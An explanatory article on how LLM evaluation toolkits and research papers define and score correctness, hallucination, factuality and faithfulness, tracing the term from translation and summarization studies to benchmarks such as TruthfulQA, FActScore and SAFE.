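# Correctness and hallucination metrics in LLM evaluation, and how they relate to factuality and faithfulness

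## What correctness and hallucination metrics compare

Correctness and hallucination metrics are scores for testing what a large language model (LLM) writes. An LLM is a computer program that learns to write from very large amounts of text. Companies build LLMs into customer-service chatbots, search tools and document assistants. Developers test these applications with evaluation toolkits, which are software packages that collect an application's answers to test questions and grade them. One widely used toolkit is DeepEval, an open-source package from the company Confident AI.

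In *LLM Evaluation Metrics*, Confident AI co-founder Jeffrey Ip writes that a correctness metric determines whether an output is factually correct "based on some ground truth", and a hallucination metric determines whether it contains "fake or made-up information".

The first definition compares the output with "some ground truth", which could be an answer that a tester wrote in advance, a company handbook or an encyclopaedia. The second definition gives nothing to compare the output with. A date that appears in none of the documents a model received may still be correct, and whether it counts as made up depends on which sources the evaluator checks. Later in the same guide, Ip remarks that hallucination is hard to score because the ground truth for an output is often hard to determine, and recommends supplying some text by hand as the ground truth.

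According to DeepEval's *Hallucination* page, the metric compares the output with a context, which is text that the developer supplies alongside the question. Confident AI likewise says that the metric treats the context as ground truth. Yet the metric's stated purpose on the DeepEval page is to find out whether the LLM generates "factually correct information", which is almost exactly how Ip defines correctness. The two metrics differ in the text they compare the output with.

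### One test case, field by field

A toolkit keeps each exchange with the application in a record, called a test case in DeepEval. DeepEval's *Single-Turn Test Case* gives the example of a customer asking about returning shoes.

| Field | Content in the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What happens if the shoes don't fit? | The user, or a tester who imitates one |
| Output | The shop gives a full refund for 30 days, free of charge | The application, during the test |
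| Reference answer ("expected output") | The customer has 30 days to get a refund, free of charge | A stored dataset |
| Context | Every customer has 30 days to get a full refund, free of charge | A stored dataset |
| Retrieved context | The shop refunds only shoes | The application's own search, during the test |

The reference answer is the answer the evaluator has stored in advance as correct. Both the reference answer and the context are static. Confident AI's *Test Cases, Goldens, and Datasets* explains that the toolkit copies them from stored test items, while the application generates a new output each time.

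A metric uses only some of these fields to produce a score. In DeepEval, scores range from 0 to 1, and the developer sets the pass threshold, which is 0.5 by default according to DeepEval's *Introduction to LLM Evaluation Metrics*. An answer that scores 0.6 passes at the default but fails if the developer raises the threshold to 0.7, so a pass rate means little without the threshold.

DeepEval has no ready-made correctness metric because its developers regard correctness as subjective. Users write their own criterion, and the standard example checks whether the output agrees with the reference answer. The hallucination metric requires the context instead and does not use the reference answer. The developers call both fields "ground truth". They also label the hallucination metric "reference-based", although its reference is a supporting document, not a stored answer.

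In the shoe example, the choice between these two fields makes no difference because the reference answer and the context agree. The retrieved context, however, contains nothing about 30 days or a charge, so the output matches the reference answer but includes details that the application didn't retrieve.

That last field exists because many applications look things up before they answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called the retriever fetches passages from a collection of documents, and the LLM answers using them. A shop's chatbot, for example, might search its policy pages for "returns" and write its reply from the paragraph it finds. The retrieved context is the text the search found, while the stored context is the text it should have found. DeepEval's developers recommend the hallucination metric for the stored text and a separate faithfulness metric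 for the retrieved text. They warn against running the hallucination metric on a live RAG system because the metric treats its context as trustworthy, and retrieved passages are often noisy.

### How a metric checks an answer

An answer of several sentences can be partly right and partly wrong, so many metrics first break it into claims, single statements that an evaluator can check one at a time. In Ip's example, a short passage about Martin Luther King Jr.'s assassination yields the claim that the assassination took place on April 4, 1968. The passage also gives the motel, the city, the gunman and the reason for King's visit, each of which can also become a claim. The evaluator turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, answers it using the comparison text, and computes a score from the answers.

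This first step can lose information. In a sample instruction from DeepEval, an advertising sentence describes a laptop with a high-resolution display "for crystal-clear visuals", but the extracted statement is only that the laptop has a high-resolution display. No later step can check the omitted phrase. Omitting a slogan is harmless, but omitting a dosage or a deadline would not be.

In DeepEval, an LLM usually does both the extracting and the checking. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade another model's output. *The Definitive Guide to LLM Evaluation*, from Arize, which makes the Phoenix toolkit, includes instructions for a judge that receives a question, a reference text and an answer, and must reply with the single word "correct" or "incorrect". An answer that is only partly right counts as incorrect.

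Arize defines correctness as whether the output accurately answers the question, but doesn't specify in that definition what text to compare the output with. In Arize's instructions to the judge, the "Reference" field contains the context, whereas DeepEval's standard example uses a stored answer as the reference. Two teams can therefore both report "correctness" after comparing their outputs with different kinds of text.

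A judge can also work with no comparison text. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes judges that grade by a list of criteria such as correctness, relevance and coherence, which they can use without being given the right answer. For factual tasks, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving the judge a reference answer because the judge may not reliably know the facts. Without a reference answer, the judge compares the response with what it learned in training.

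Checking a claim against a comparison text means judging textual entailment, or whether one text follows from another. The usual standard, which *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017) adopts, is looser than logical proof. A text entails a statement if people who read the text would typically conclude that the statement is most likely true. In *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025) use the example "it is cold and wet". This sentence entails "it is cold" and contradicts "it is not cold and wet". Its relation to "it is cold and windy" is called neutral, because it contains nothing about wind and so neither entails nor contradicts that statement. Gogoulou and colleagues count both the contradiction and the added wind as hallucinations, but not the omission of "wet", even if it makes the paraphrase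 poor.

People often disagree about whether a claim is neutral. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, collected five judgements on each of 225 pairs of short texts labelled neutral in an older dataset. The judgements were unanimous for only 105 pairs. Another 68 pairs had one dissenter, and the remaining 52 had a wider split. The new majority chose entailment instead of neutral for 31 pairs. The annotators were not simply guessing, since their average confidence was still 4.67 on a six-point scale when they split three to two. The sample contains only pairs from the neutral category, so it probably overstates how much people would disagree about ordinary answers, but hallucination metrics differ most on this kind of claim.

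### Factuality and faithfulness

Research on text generation distinguishes factuality from faithfulness. Factuality is the degree to which an output is true of the world, whatever its source contains. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source or context supports the output, whether or not that source is true. Several toolkits call faithfulness to a supplied context "groundedness".

A statement can be true even if the source text doesn't support it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) give an example in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, an early study to separate the two ideas. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A model's one-sentence summary dated the election to 2016, a year the article never mentions. The year is correct, and the journalist who wrote the human summary had also added it, so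 "2016" passes a check against real-world facts but fails a check against the article. The model's summary also called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", which fails both checks. A single verdict on the whole sentence would not have distinguished the correct but unsupported year from the wrong name.

The reverse case, a statement that is supported but false, is easy to produce on purpose. In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) had an LLM write passages of fabricated evidence for false statements, such as that wood is magnetic, then told other models to answer questions using only those passages. A model that answers that wood is magnetic is faithful to its context but wrong about the world. The test still scores this answer as correct, because the reference answer is the one the passage supports. Agreement with a reference answer is therefore evidence of truth only if the reference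 answer is true.

Whether factuality and faithfulness come apart at all depends on what an author takes as the fact, as *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out. With the source document as the fact, the two coincide. *HalluLens* (2025) places the difference between hallucination and factuality in the same spot, the reference source that the evaluator uses. (Faithfulness has an unrelated second sense, which *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) records: whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal reasoning. The toolkits' faithfulness metrics do not measure that.)

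Toolkit makers mostly treat hallucination as a lack of faithfulness. In *Evaluating*, part of the documentation for the RAG toolkit LlamaIndex, correctness means matching the reference answer, and the test for hallucination is whether the response is faithful to the retrieved text. Arize puts hallucination and faithfulness under a single heading. It counts a response as faithful only if the context fully supports it and it contains no "made-up information", the same phrase Ip uses to define hallucination. Each of these metrics compares one text with another, so it measures factual accuracy only to the extent that somebody has checked the comparison text against the facts.

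Toolkit makers disagree about how to score the neutral claims. The chatbot in the shoe example promised a free refund for 30 days, but its search had found only that the shop refunds shoes. Ip's recipe for a faithfulness score lets the judge answer "yes", "no" or "idk" (I don't know) for each claim and counts every "idk" as truthful, so the promise passes. Langfuse, another open-source toolkit, would count the promise as a hallucination. Its *Hallucination detection for LLM apps* argues that detection should treat unsupported and false claims alike, because an application that promises answers from its documents cannot verify an extra claim even if it happens to be true.

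Either rule can misjudge an answer. The stored context confirms the 30 days, so the strict rule flags a true answer. If the shop's real limit were 14 days, the lenient rule would pass a false answer, and a customer might rely on it. A correctness or hallucination score is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows what the evaluator compared the answer with and how the evaluator treated claims that the comparison text neither supported nor contradicted.

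## 2018 to 2020: hallucination as text its source does not support

Langfuse's strict rule, under which an unsupported promise is a hallucination even if it is true, goes back to research that predates the toolkits. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers in machine translation, image captioning and news summarization began to describe some of their systems' output as hallucinated. Each system had to convey the content of a source, such as a German sentence or a photograph. The researchers therefore judged the output against its source, and most asked only later whether it was true of the world.

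### Translations unrelated to the sentence

By 2018, neural machine translation, in which a network learns to translate from paired sentences, was in wide use. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) showed that these systems sometimes produced translations "completely untethered from the source material", which they named hallucinations. Adding a single token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) to a sentence that the system had translated acceptably could trigger one. Later papers usually cite this work as Lee and colleagues, after the co-author Katherine Lee.

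Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, set out the test as a procedure:

1. The system translates a sentence, and the researchers compare the result with a human reference translation. They keep the sentence only if it scores above 0.09, which rules out sentences that the system translates badly anyway.
2. They insert a token into the source sentence, and the system translates it again.
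3. They compare the second translation with the first. If the score is below 0.01, the two have almost no words in common, and the second counts as a hallucination.

The score is a version of BLEU, a standard measure of how many words and short word sequences two texts share, adjusted to ignore sequences longer than two words. No step compares the translation with the meaning of the source sentence. The test relies on the assumption that one stray token should barely change a translation, so a complete change means the system is no longer translating the sentence.

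According to the blogger Anwarvic's walk-through of the paper, the researchers provoked hallucinations in 73% of the German test sentences by inserting common, mid-frequency, rare and punctuation tokens at several positions. The figure fell to 48% when the system weighed several candidate translations instead of always choosing the most likely next word. These percentages measure how easily the researchers could break the system, and ordinary users would have seen hallucinations far less often.

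The hallucination rate also depends heavily on the denominator. Raunak and colleagues took the 100 training sentences that their system had memorised most strongly and added each of 30 common tokens, one at a time, to the start. Of these sentences, 51 produced a hallucination at least once, compared with 1 of 100 randomly chosen sentences. The memorised sentences produced 431 hallucinations in at most 3,000 attempts, so the rate was 51% per sentence but about 14% per attempt.

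Some translations were unrelated to the source even though no token had been inserted. In one example from Raunak and colleagues, a German sentence about the need for rigorous controls came out as English beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history". People had to find such cases by reading, which was slow. *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022) automated the search by comparing each output with the human reference translation, keeping the 0.01 threshold. Like many correctness metrics, this test compared the output with a reference answer, but its passing score was very low. *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models* (2023) applied a version of the insertion test to two LLMs, LLaMA and Alpaca, and found fewer hallucinations in Alpaca, which is LLaMA further trained to follow instructions.

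### Objects missing from the picture

An image-captioning system can go wrong in a smaller way, by describing a photograph well but adding an object that isn't there. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a metric for this error called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has two forms:

- CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned
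- CHAIRs = captions with a hallucinated object ÷ all captions

One system captioned a photograph "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench in the photograph. The caption mentions three objects (the woman, the phone and the bench) and one is hallucinated, so CHAIRi is 1/3. CHAIRs for this caption is 1. Another system left out the bench and scored 0 on both.

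CIDEr and SPICE, two standard scores that compare a caption with captions written by people, nevertheless ranked the bench caption higher (0.87 against 0.54 on CIDEr). A caption can score well despite a wrong word if enough of its other words are right. Training a system to raise its CIDEr score could also make hallucination worse. Such training raised the TopDown system's CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of its captions with an invented object grew from 8.4% to 13.6%. Across the systems that Rohrbach and colleagues examined on the standard test images, this share ranged from 7.4% to 17.7%. The dining table was the most frequently invented object for nearly every system, often after the word "sitting", which suggests that the systems relied more on which words usually appear together than on the image.

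Rohrbach and colleagues determined which objects a photograph contained by combining object labels with human-written captions. Neither source was complete, since the labels included dining tables but not coffee tables, and people often left objects out of their captions. Using only one of them made the metric overcount hallucinations. The metric covered only 80 kinds of object, so a caption could mention an object of another kind that wasn't there, or get a colour wrong, without affecting the score.

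CHAIR is still in use. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) reports it for models that take both images and text, using detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens. The captions of 2018 averaged about nine words. A longer description is more likely to include at least one wrong object, so the paper's CHAIRs percentage is not comparable with the earlier ones.

An image caption describes the same photograph that serves as its source, so a caption that mentions an object the photograph doesn't support is usually wrong. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* later allowed for objects that the image can neither confirm nor rule out. Written sources leave out far more. In the November 2018 blog post *Hallucination in Neural NLG*, Reiter (2018) discussed systems that turn a data record into a sentence. One record described Cotto, a coffee shop near The Bakers. One system added that Cotto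 had low prices, which the record didn't mention, and another called it a pub. Reiter considered both errors unacceptable. A customer who went there for the low prices might find it expensive.

BLEU could miss such errors. Against the reference "Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers", Reiter expected the false pub sentence to outscore an accurate version that used two sentences. The pub sentence shares six of its seven words with the reference, while the accurate version shares eight of eleven because it adds words such as "it is located". A reader commented that Google's translator kept turning prices in Danish kroner into Swedish or Norwegian kroner. The insertion test for translation would not have counted that error either, since nearly all the other words stay the same.

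### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination in news summaries

Maynez and colleagues, who gave the Goldsmith example above, collected five summaries for each of 500 articles from a BBC dataset. Four came from different systems, and the fifth was the one-sentence introduction a journalist had written for the article. Three trained annotators judged each of the 2,500 pairs of article and summary. They marked every stretch of the summary that the article did not support, but not paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the article, and they ignored how well the summary was written. They then labelled each marked stretch as one of two types.

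An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source. One system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", although the article mentioned Khan only as a likely candidate. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the source does not contain, such as the first name "Nigel" for Goldsmith.

Later papers usually define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations differently. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives the version that became standard, in which intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source and extrinsic ones cannot be verified from it. Maynez and colleagues classed the wrong surname "Goldwin" as extrinsic because it appears nowhere in the article, but under the standard version it is intrinsic because it contradicts the article, which calls the man Goldsmith. Maynez and colleagues' definition also allows an intrinsic hallucination to be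 true. If an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, a journalist who writes "President Obama" has combined them correctly but without support from the article. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) differs from both versions and uses "extrinsic" for text inconsistent with training data or reality.

The table gives percentages of the 500 summaries from each writer. A summary counts as hallucinated if all three annotators marked at least one word in common.

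| Writer of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either type | Hallucinated but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen, which can copy words from the article | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.6 |
| TConvS2S, guided by the article's topics | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.4 |
| TranS2S, trained only on this dataset | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 4.6 |
| BertS2S, which had first learned from other text | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 7.8 |
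| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not judged |

The journalists added unsupported material about as often as the systems did. They knew the story and wrote their summaries as introductions to it, so they included facts that the article did not repeat. The systems learned from these summaries to add details of their own, but they lacked the journalists' knowledge of the story.

For the last column, annotators checked the systems' hallucinated summaries against the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. A summary passed only if all three annotators found it true. About 6% of the system summaries with extrinsic content passed overall, and about 10% of those from BertS2S, the best system. Maynez and colleagues concluded that most hallucinations were wrong as well as unsupported. However, their check judged whole sentences, so a summary with a true addition still failed if it also contained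 a false one. The share of individual additions that were true must have been higher than the table suggests.

Annotators agreed more about whether text was true than about whether its source supported it. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.88 to 0.91 for truth and 0.67 to 0.73 for hallucination.

Maynez and colleagues then tested whether automatic scores could replace the annotators. The figures below are Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two rankings agree, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order).

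| Automatic score | What it compares the summary with | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | The journalist's summary | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore (words with similar meanings) | The journalist's summary | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| Question answering | The article | 0.044 | 0.027 |
| Entailment | The article | 0.431 | 0.264 |

The Goldsmith example shows the weakness of ROUGE. A summary that wrongly described him as "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and as already elected mayor scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, while a far more accurate summary scored 50.0.

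Comparing a summary with its article did not guarantee a useful score. The question-answering method, for example, generated questions from the summary and checked whether they had the same answers in the article. One system had invented the collapse of a coal mine. The question generated from this claim was what type of mine had collapsed, and the method found the matching answer, "coal", in the article, so it did not detect the invention.

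Entailment did best, although the classifier was trained on pairs of single sentences rather than full articles. Maynez and colleagues used it to pick one of the four systems' summaries for each article. This raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5%, from 26.9% for BertS2S alone, but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9. They warned that a system could score well on entailment by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always entails. The classifier also rated 41.8% of BertS2S's summaries as supported by the article but only 32.8% of the journalists', even though the journalists knew the facts.

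### True sentences that count as hallucinations

Researchers had reasons to use this definition, even though it counts most BBC introductions as hallucinations. In summarisation, as Liu and colleagues explain, the source document usually defines what is true, whatever the facts outside it. Someone who reads only the summary will assume that its contents come from the article. The definition was also practical, because an annotator could judge support by reading one article, while judging truth might require searching the web. Maynez and colleagues gave researchers another reason to distrust unsupported text when they found that very little of it was true when checked.

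Maynez and colleagues reported that the field had no consensus on whether to tolerate true additions that the source did not support. They favoured accepting such additions when they improved the summary. They called them "factual hallucinations", a term that only makes sense if "hallucination" means unsupported.

*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) argued for keeping factually correct hallucinations in summaries. In its main example, an article refers only to "Mr Juncker", and the summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The added title and first name are correct and help a reader who doesn't know who he is.

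To count such cases, Cao and colleagues labelled each named person, place, date or number in 800 summaries of BBC articles written by BART, a newer system. Of the 2,838 items, 67.7% were supported by the article, 15.5% were unsupported but true, and 14.8% were unsupported and not true. The remaining 1.9%, which they left out of their experiments, were intrinsic hallucinations, such as placing a power station in Swansea when the article gave Swansea as a man's home town.

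About half of the extrinsic additions (441 of 862, or 51%) were true, whereas 6% of summaries with extrinsic content had passed the earlier check. The systems were different, and each addition was now judged separately, so one wrong name no longer made the rest of the sentence count as false. If anything, 51% is too low, because the annotators labelled an item not true whenever they could find no evidence either way.

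Cao and colleagues also built a classifier to tell the two kinds of addition apart. It works from two probabilities for each item:

- Prior probability = P(item | rest of the summary)
- Posterior probability = P(item | rest of the summary, article)

A language model calculates the prior by filling in a blank in place of the item, without seeing the article. A second model calculates the posterior by filling in the same blank with the article available. False additions tended to have low values for both, while true additions tended to have a high posterior. The classifier uses both values, and whether the item appears in the article, to find the 20 most similar items that people had already labelled. It then gives the new item the most common label among them.

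Checking whether an item appeared in the article identified hallucinations with 92.9% accuracy, almost matching the classifier's 93.1%. The classifier judged whether items were true with 91.0% accuracy, but the simple check reached only 81.3% because it treated every addition as false. These averages include the many supported items, which are easier to classify. When the classifier had to separate supported items, true additions and false additions, it caught only 56% of the false additions, and 39% of the items it labelled as true additions belonged in another group. It also relied on probabilities from text the models had learned from, without looking anything up, so a politician's former title might still look likely after someone else had taken the job.

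Cao and colleagues then trained a summariser with a penalty for each item that the classifier labelled false. With a moderate penalty, the share of items labelled true rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, but these labels came from the same classifier used in training. Scores on two separate metrics that compare summaries with their articles rose by less, from 25.9 to 26.5 and from 34.6 to 37.3.

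## 2021 to 2024: hallucination comes to include false statements about the world

Summaries and translations can be checked for faithfulness to a source text, but a chat model often answers without one. Someone who asks ChatGPT who invented the telephone supplies no document, so the model answers from what it learned in training. Liu and colleagues explain that as language models became more capable, researchers began to use "hallucination" for fluent text that is wrong about the world, often without specifying which body of knowledge it contradicts. In place of a source text, evaluators first used human judges with reference answers, and later Wikipedia and web search.

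### TruthfulQA: truthful answers and informative answers

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. A model that learns to imitate text from the web also learns the superstitions in it, so Lin and colleagues called such answers imitative falsehoods. They wrote that models' false statements range "from subtle inaccuracies to wild hallucinations", using the word "hallucinations" even though their questions came with no source text.

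The test gives each answer two scores:

- An answer is truthful if it avoids asserting a false statement.
- An answer is informative if it reduces the uncertainty that the question raised.

"No comment" and "I don't know" count as truthful because they assert nothing false. This holds even if the model might have answered correctly given a different prompt, because Lin and colleagues saw no systematic way to decide whether a model "knows" something. A model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would get a perfect score for truthfulness but be useless, which is why the test needs the second score.

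The standard of truth is strict, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false because it holds only within astrology. Lin and colleagues graded the answers themselves. For each question, they used a set of true and false reference answers and a supporting source, such as a Wikipedia page. The table compares GPT-3, given the prompt that made it most truthful, with one person who answered 250 of the questions and could use the internet.

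| Share of answers | GPT-3 | Human participant |
|---|---|---|
| True | 58% | 94% |
| True and informative | 21% | 87% |
| False and informative | 42% | 6% |

By subtraction, 37% of GPT-3's answers were true but uninformative, compared with 7% of the person's. Changing the prompt had a large effect on how often GPT-3 was truthful but not on how often it was both truthful and informative. The prompts that made it more truthful seem to have done so mainly by making it more evasive.

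Larger models were generally less truthful, although more informative. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. These results apply to models from 2019 to 2021, and the questions were unusually hard for them. Lin and colleagues tested candidate questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They used that experience to write the other 380. The 42% therefore doesn't estimate how often GPT-3 misled people who asked it ordinary questions.

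### FActScore: the share of claims that Wikipedia supports

Most TruthfulQA questions need only a sentence in reply. A biography contains dozens of claims, some right and some wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so even a single sentence was too large a unit to grade. Their method has four steps:

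1. The evaluator asks a model for a biography of a named person and sets aside any refusal.
2. Annotators split the biography into claims, which Min and colleagues call "atomic facts".
3. Other annotators look for each claim in the English Wikipedia and label it supported, not supported or irrelevant to the person.
4. The evaluator divides the number of supported claims by the number of all claims. The model's FActScore is the average of these shares over the biographies it wrote.

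Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, and taught at Oxford. The sentence contains five claims: the city, the year, the two prizes and the Oxford post. Wikipedia supports the first four, so the biography scores 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Every claim has equal weight, so the score would be the same if the model had named the right university but the wrong birth year.

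Min and colleagues used the method to test three commercial systems of the time on 183 people with Wikipedia pages. One of the systems, PerplexityAI, searched the web before answering.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Claims per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people it wrote about became more obscure. All three systems also made more errors towards the end of a biography than at the start. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automated version in which a language model checks each claim against retrieved Wikipedia passages. Its estimates came within 2% of the human scores. They used it on 6,500 biographies from 13 models. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored well above the publicly available models but far below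 human writers.

FActScore is meant to measure factual precision, but it records whether Wikipedia supports a claim. Min and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that sources often conflict and that an evaluator should therefore name one that users trust instead of appealing to a single global truth. The calculation is the same as for a faithfulness score, with Wikipedia in place of the source document, but the model was never asked to stick to Wikipedia.

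Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that only 13 contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Wikipedia would probably have mentioned another seven if they were true, such as the claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Five were subjective, often because PerplexityAI had copied an opinion from Wikipedia. In three cases the annotators had made a mistake, and in one Wikipedia was inconsistent and wrong. The remaining claim was irrelevant.

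The average also leaves out refusals. If each refusal had scored zero, ChatGPT's FActScore would have been 50.0% instead of 58.3%. A model can also raise its score by stating only the few things it is most sure of. Min and colleagues acknowledged both problems and left measuring recall, meaning how many of the relevant facts a response includes, to later work.

### SAFE and F1@K: a target number of facts

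In 2024 Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. It uses a language model to split a response into claims and check each one against Google Search results, which cover far more subjects than biographies. To measure recall as well, an evaluator would ideally have a list of every fact that a good answer should contain. For open-ended questions, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers such a list infeasible. SAFE's metric, F1@K, uses a number instead. K is how many supported claims a response needs for full recall. If S is the number of supported claims in a response:

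- Precision P = S ÷ all claims checked
- Recall R = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1
- F1@K = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

This average of P and R is low if either one is low. The table shows it for the Curie biography and three other possible responses, with two values of K.

| Response | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@5 | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie biography above | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
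| "She was born in Warsaw" | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Longer biography | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

The one-claim response has the best precision but scores poorly on F1@K. If a model answered four prompts, giving one response of each kind, its FActScore would be 0.80 and its average F1@5 would be 0.47. The choice of K can also change how responses rank, since the five-claim biography scores higher than the longer one when K is 5 but lower when K is 10.

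Researchers set K in different ways. *FactAlign* (2024) uses 100 and, following SAFE, adds to every prompt a request for as many details and examples as possible. Without that request, F1@100 would penalise a model for giving a short answer to a simple question. *VERISCORE* (2024) sets K to the median number of claims in all the models' responses to a type of question, so a model's score depends partly on how much the other models write. *VERISCORE* also describes high factual precision as "low hallucination", so by 2024 the word could apply to a response that had no source document and was checked against the web.

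*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) argues that K is a "semi-arbitrary constant" that does not reflect how many claims a full answer would contain. It reports precision and the number of supported claims instead. *Beyond Precision* (2026) goes back to using a list of facts, which it extracts from documents retrieved for each question, and measures how many of them the response covers. True but irrelevant padding does not increase this recall, although the result depends on which documents the search finds.

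### From one failure to two: the Ji and Huang surveys

Two widely cited surveys redefined hallucination during these years. The earlier one, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, by Ji and colleagues, appeared in February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It defines hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content" and calls faithfulness its antonym. The definition still requires a source, but the source depends on the task. For a summary, it is the article; for a chatbot, it can be the conversation so far or external knowledge; and for question answering, it is knowledge of the world.

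This allowed Ji and colleagues to treat an ordinary factual error as unfaithfulness. In one of their examples, a system describes the Dow Jones Industrial Average as an index of 30 major US stock indexes, while Wikipedia describes it as an index of 30 prominent companies. They treat Wikipedia as the source, so they class the contradiction as an intrinsic hallucination. They also count some true statements as hallucinations. If a model reveals somebody's real email address from its training data, they consider that a hallucination because the address was not in the input.

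In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) dropped the requirement that a hallucination be defined relative to a source. They argued that the older categories suited systems built for one task, whereas LLMs answer open-ended requests and mostly make factual errors. They divided hallucination into factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination, with the following subtypes.

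| Kind | What goes wrong | Example from Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | The output contradicts known facts | Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone |
| Factuality | Nobody can verify the output | Building the Eiffel Tower led to the extinction of the "Parisian tiger" |
| Faithfulness | The output departs from the instruction | Asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, the model replies that it is Paris |
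| Faithfulness | The output conflicts with the context | The supplied text places the Nile's origin in the Great Lakes region, but the summary places it in mountain ranges |
| Faithfulness | The output contradicts itself | Having reached 2x = 8, the model concludes that x = 3 |

Maynez and colleagues had asked only whether an article supported its summary. Huang and colleagues extend faithfulness to include following the user's instructions and reasoning consistently. The reply about Paris is true, and no supplied document contradicts it, but it counts as a hallucination because the user wanted a translation. This fits poorly with their general description of hallucination as "plausible yet nonfactual content". Factuality and faithfulness hallucinations also overlap, since x = 3 is both wrong and inconsistent with the previous step.

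*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) attributes the difference between the surveys to the systems they covered. Ji and colleagues' categories came from work on task-specific models such as summarisers, whereas Huang and colleagues designed theirs around how general-purpose LLMs carry out tasks.

### One word for both failures

Huang and colleagues' division has since become common. Cossio lists it as one of two widely accepted ways to classify hallucinations, alongside the division into intrinsic and extrinsic. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, reports that evaluations of hallucination in LLMs generally focus on factuality and faithfulness. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) calls these two the common categories and cites Huang and colleagues.

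Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, adopt the division with slightly different subtypes. Huang and colleagues had given a contradiction as their example of a conflict with the context, which left it unclear how to classify a true addition. Yang and colleagues count any content that goes beyond the supplied context as a faithfulness hallucination. The correct but unsupported "2016" in the Goldsmith summary would therefore be a faithfulness hallucination but not a factuality hallucination.

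Papers still define hallucination differently. *HalluScan* (2026) makes ignored instructions a third category, separate from faithfulness. *HalluScore* (2026) labels each answer for both factuality and faithfulness, but its only context is the role and question in the prompt, so a faithfulness hallucination is an answer that misinterprets the question. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) sort hallucinations by whether they arise from data, training or generation, but their definition covers false, contradictory and ungrounded content.

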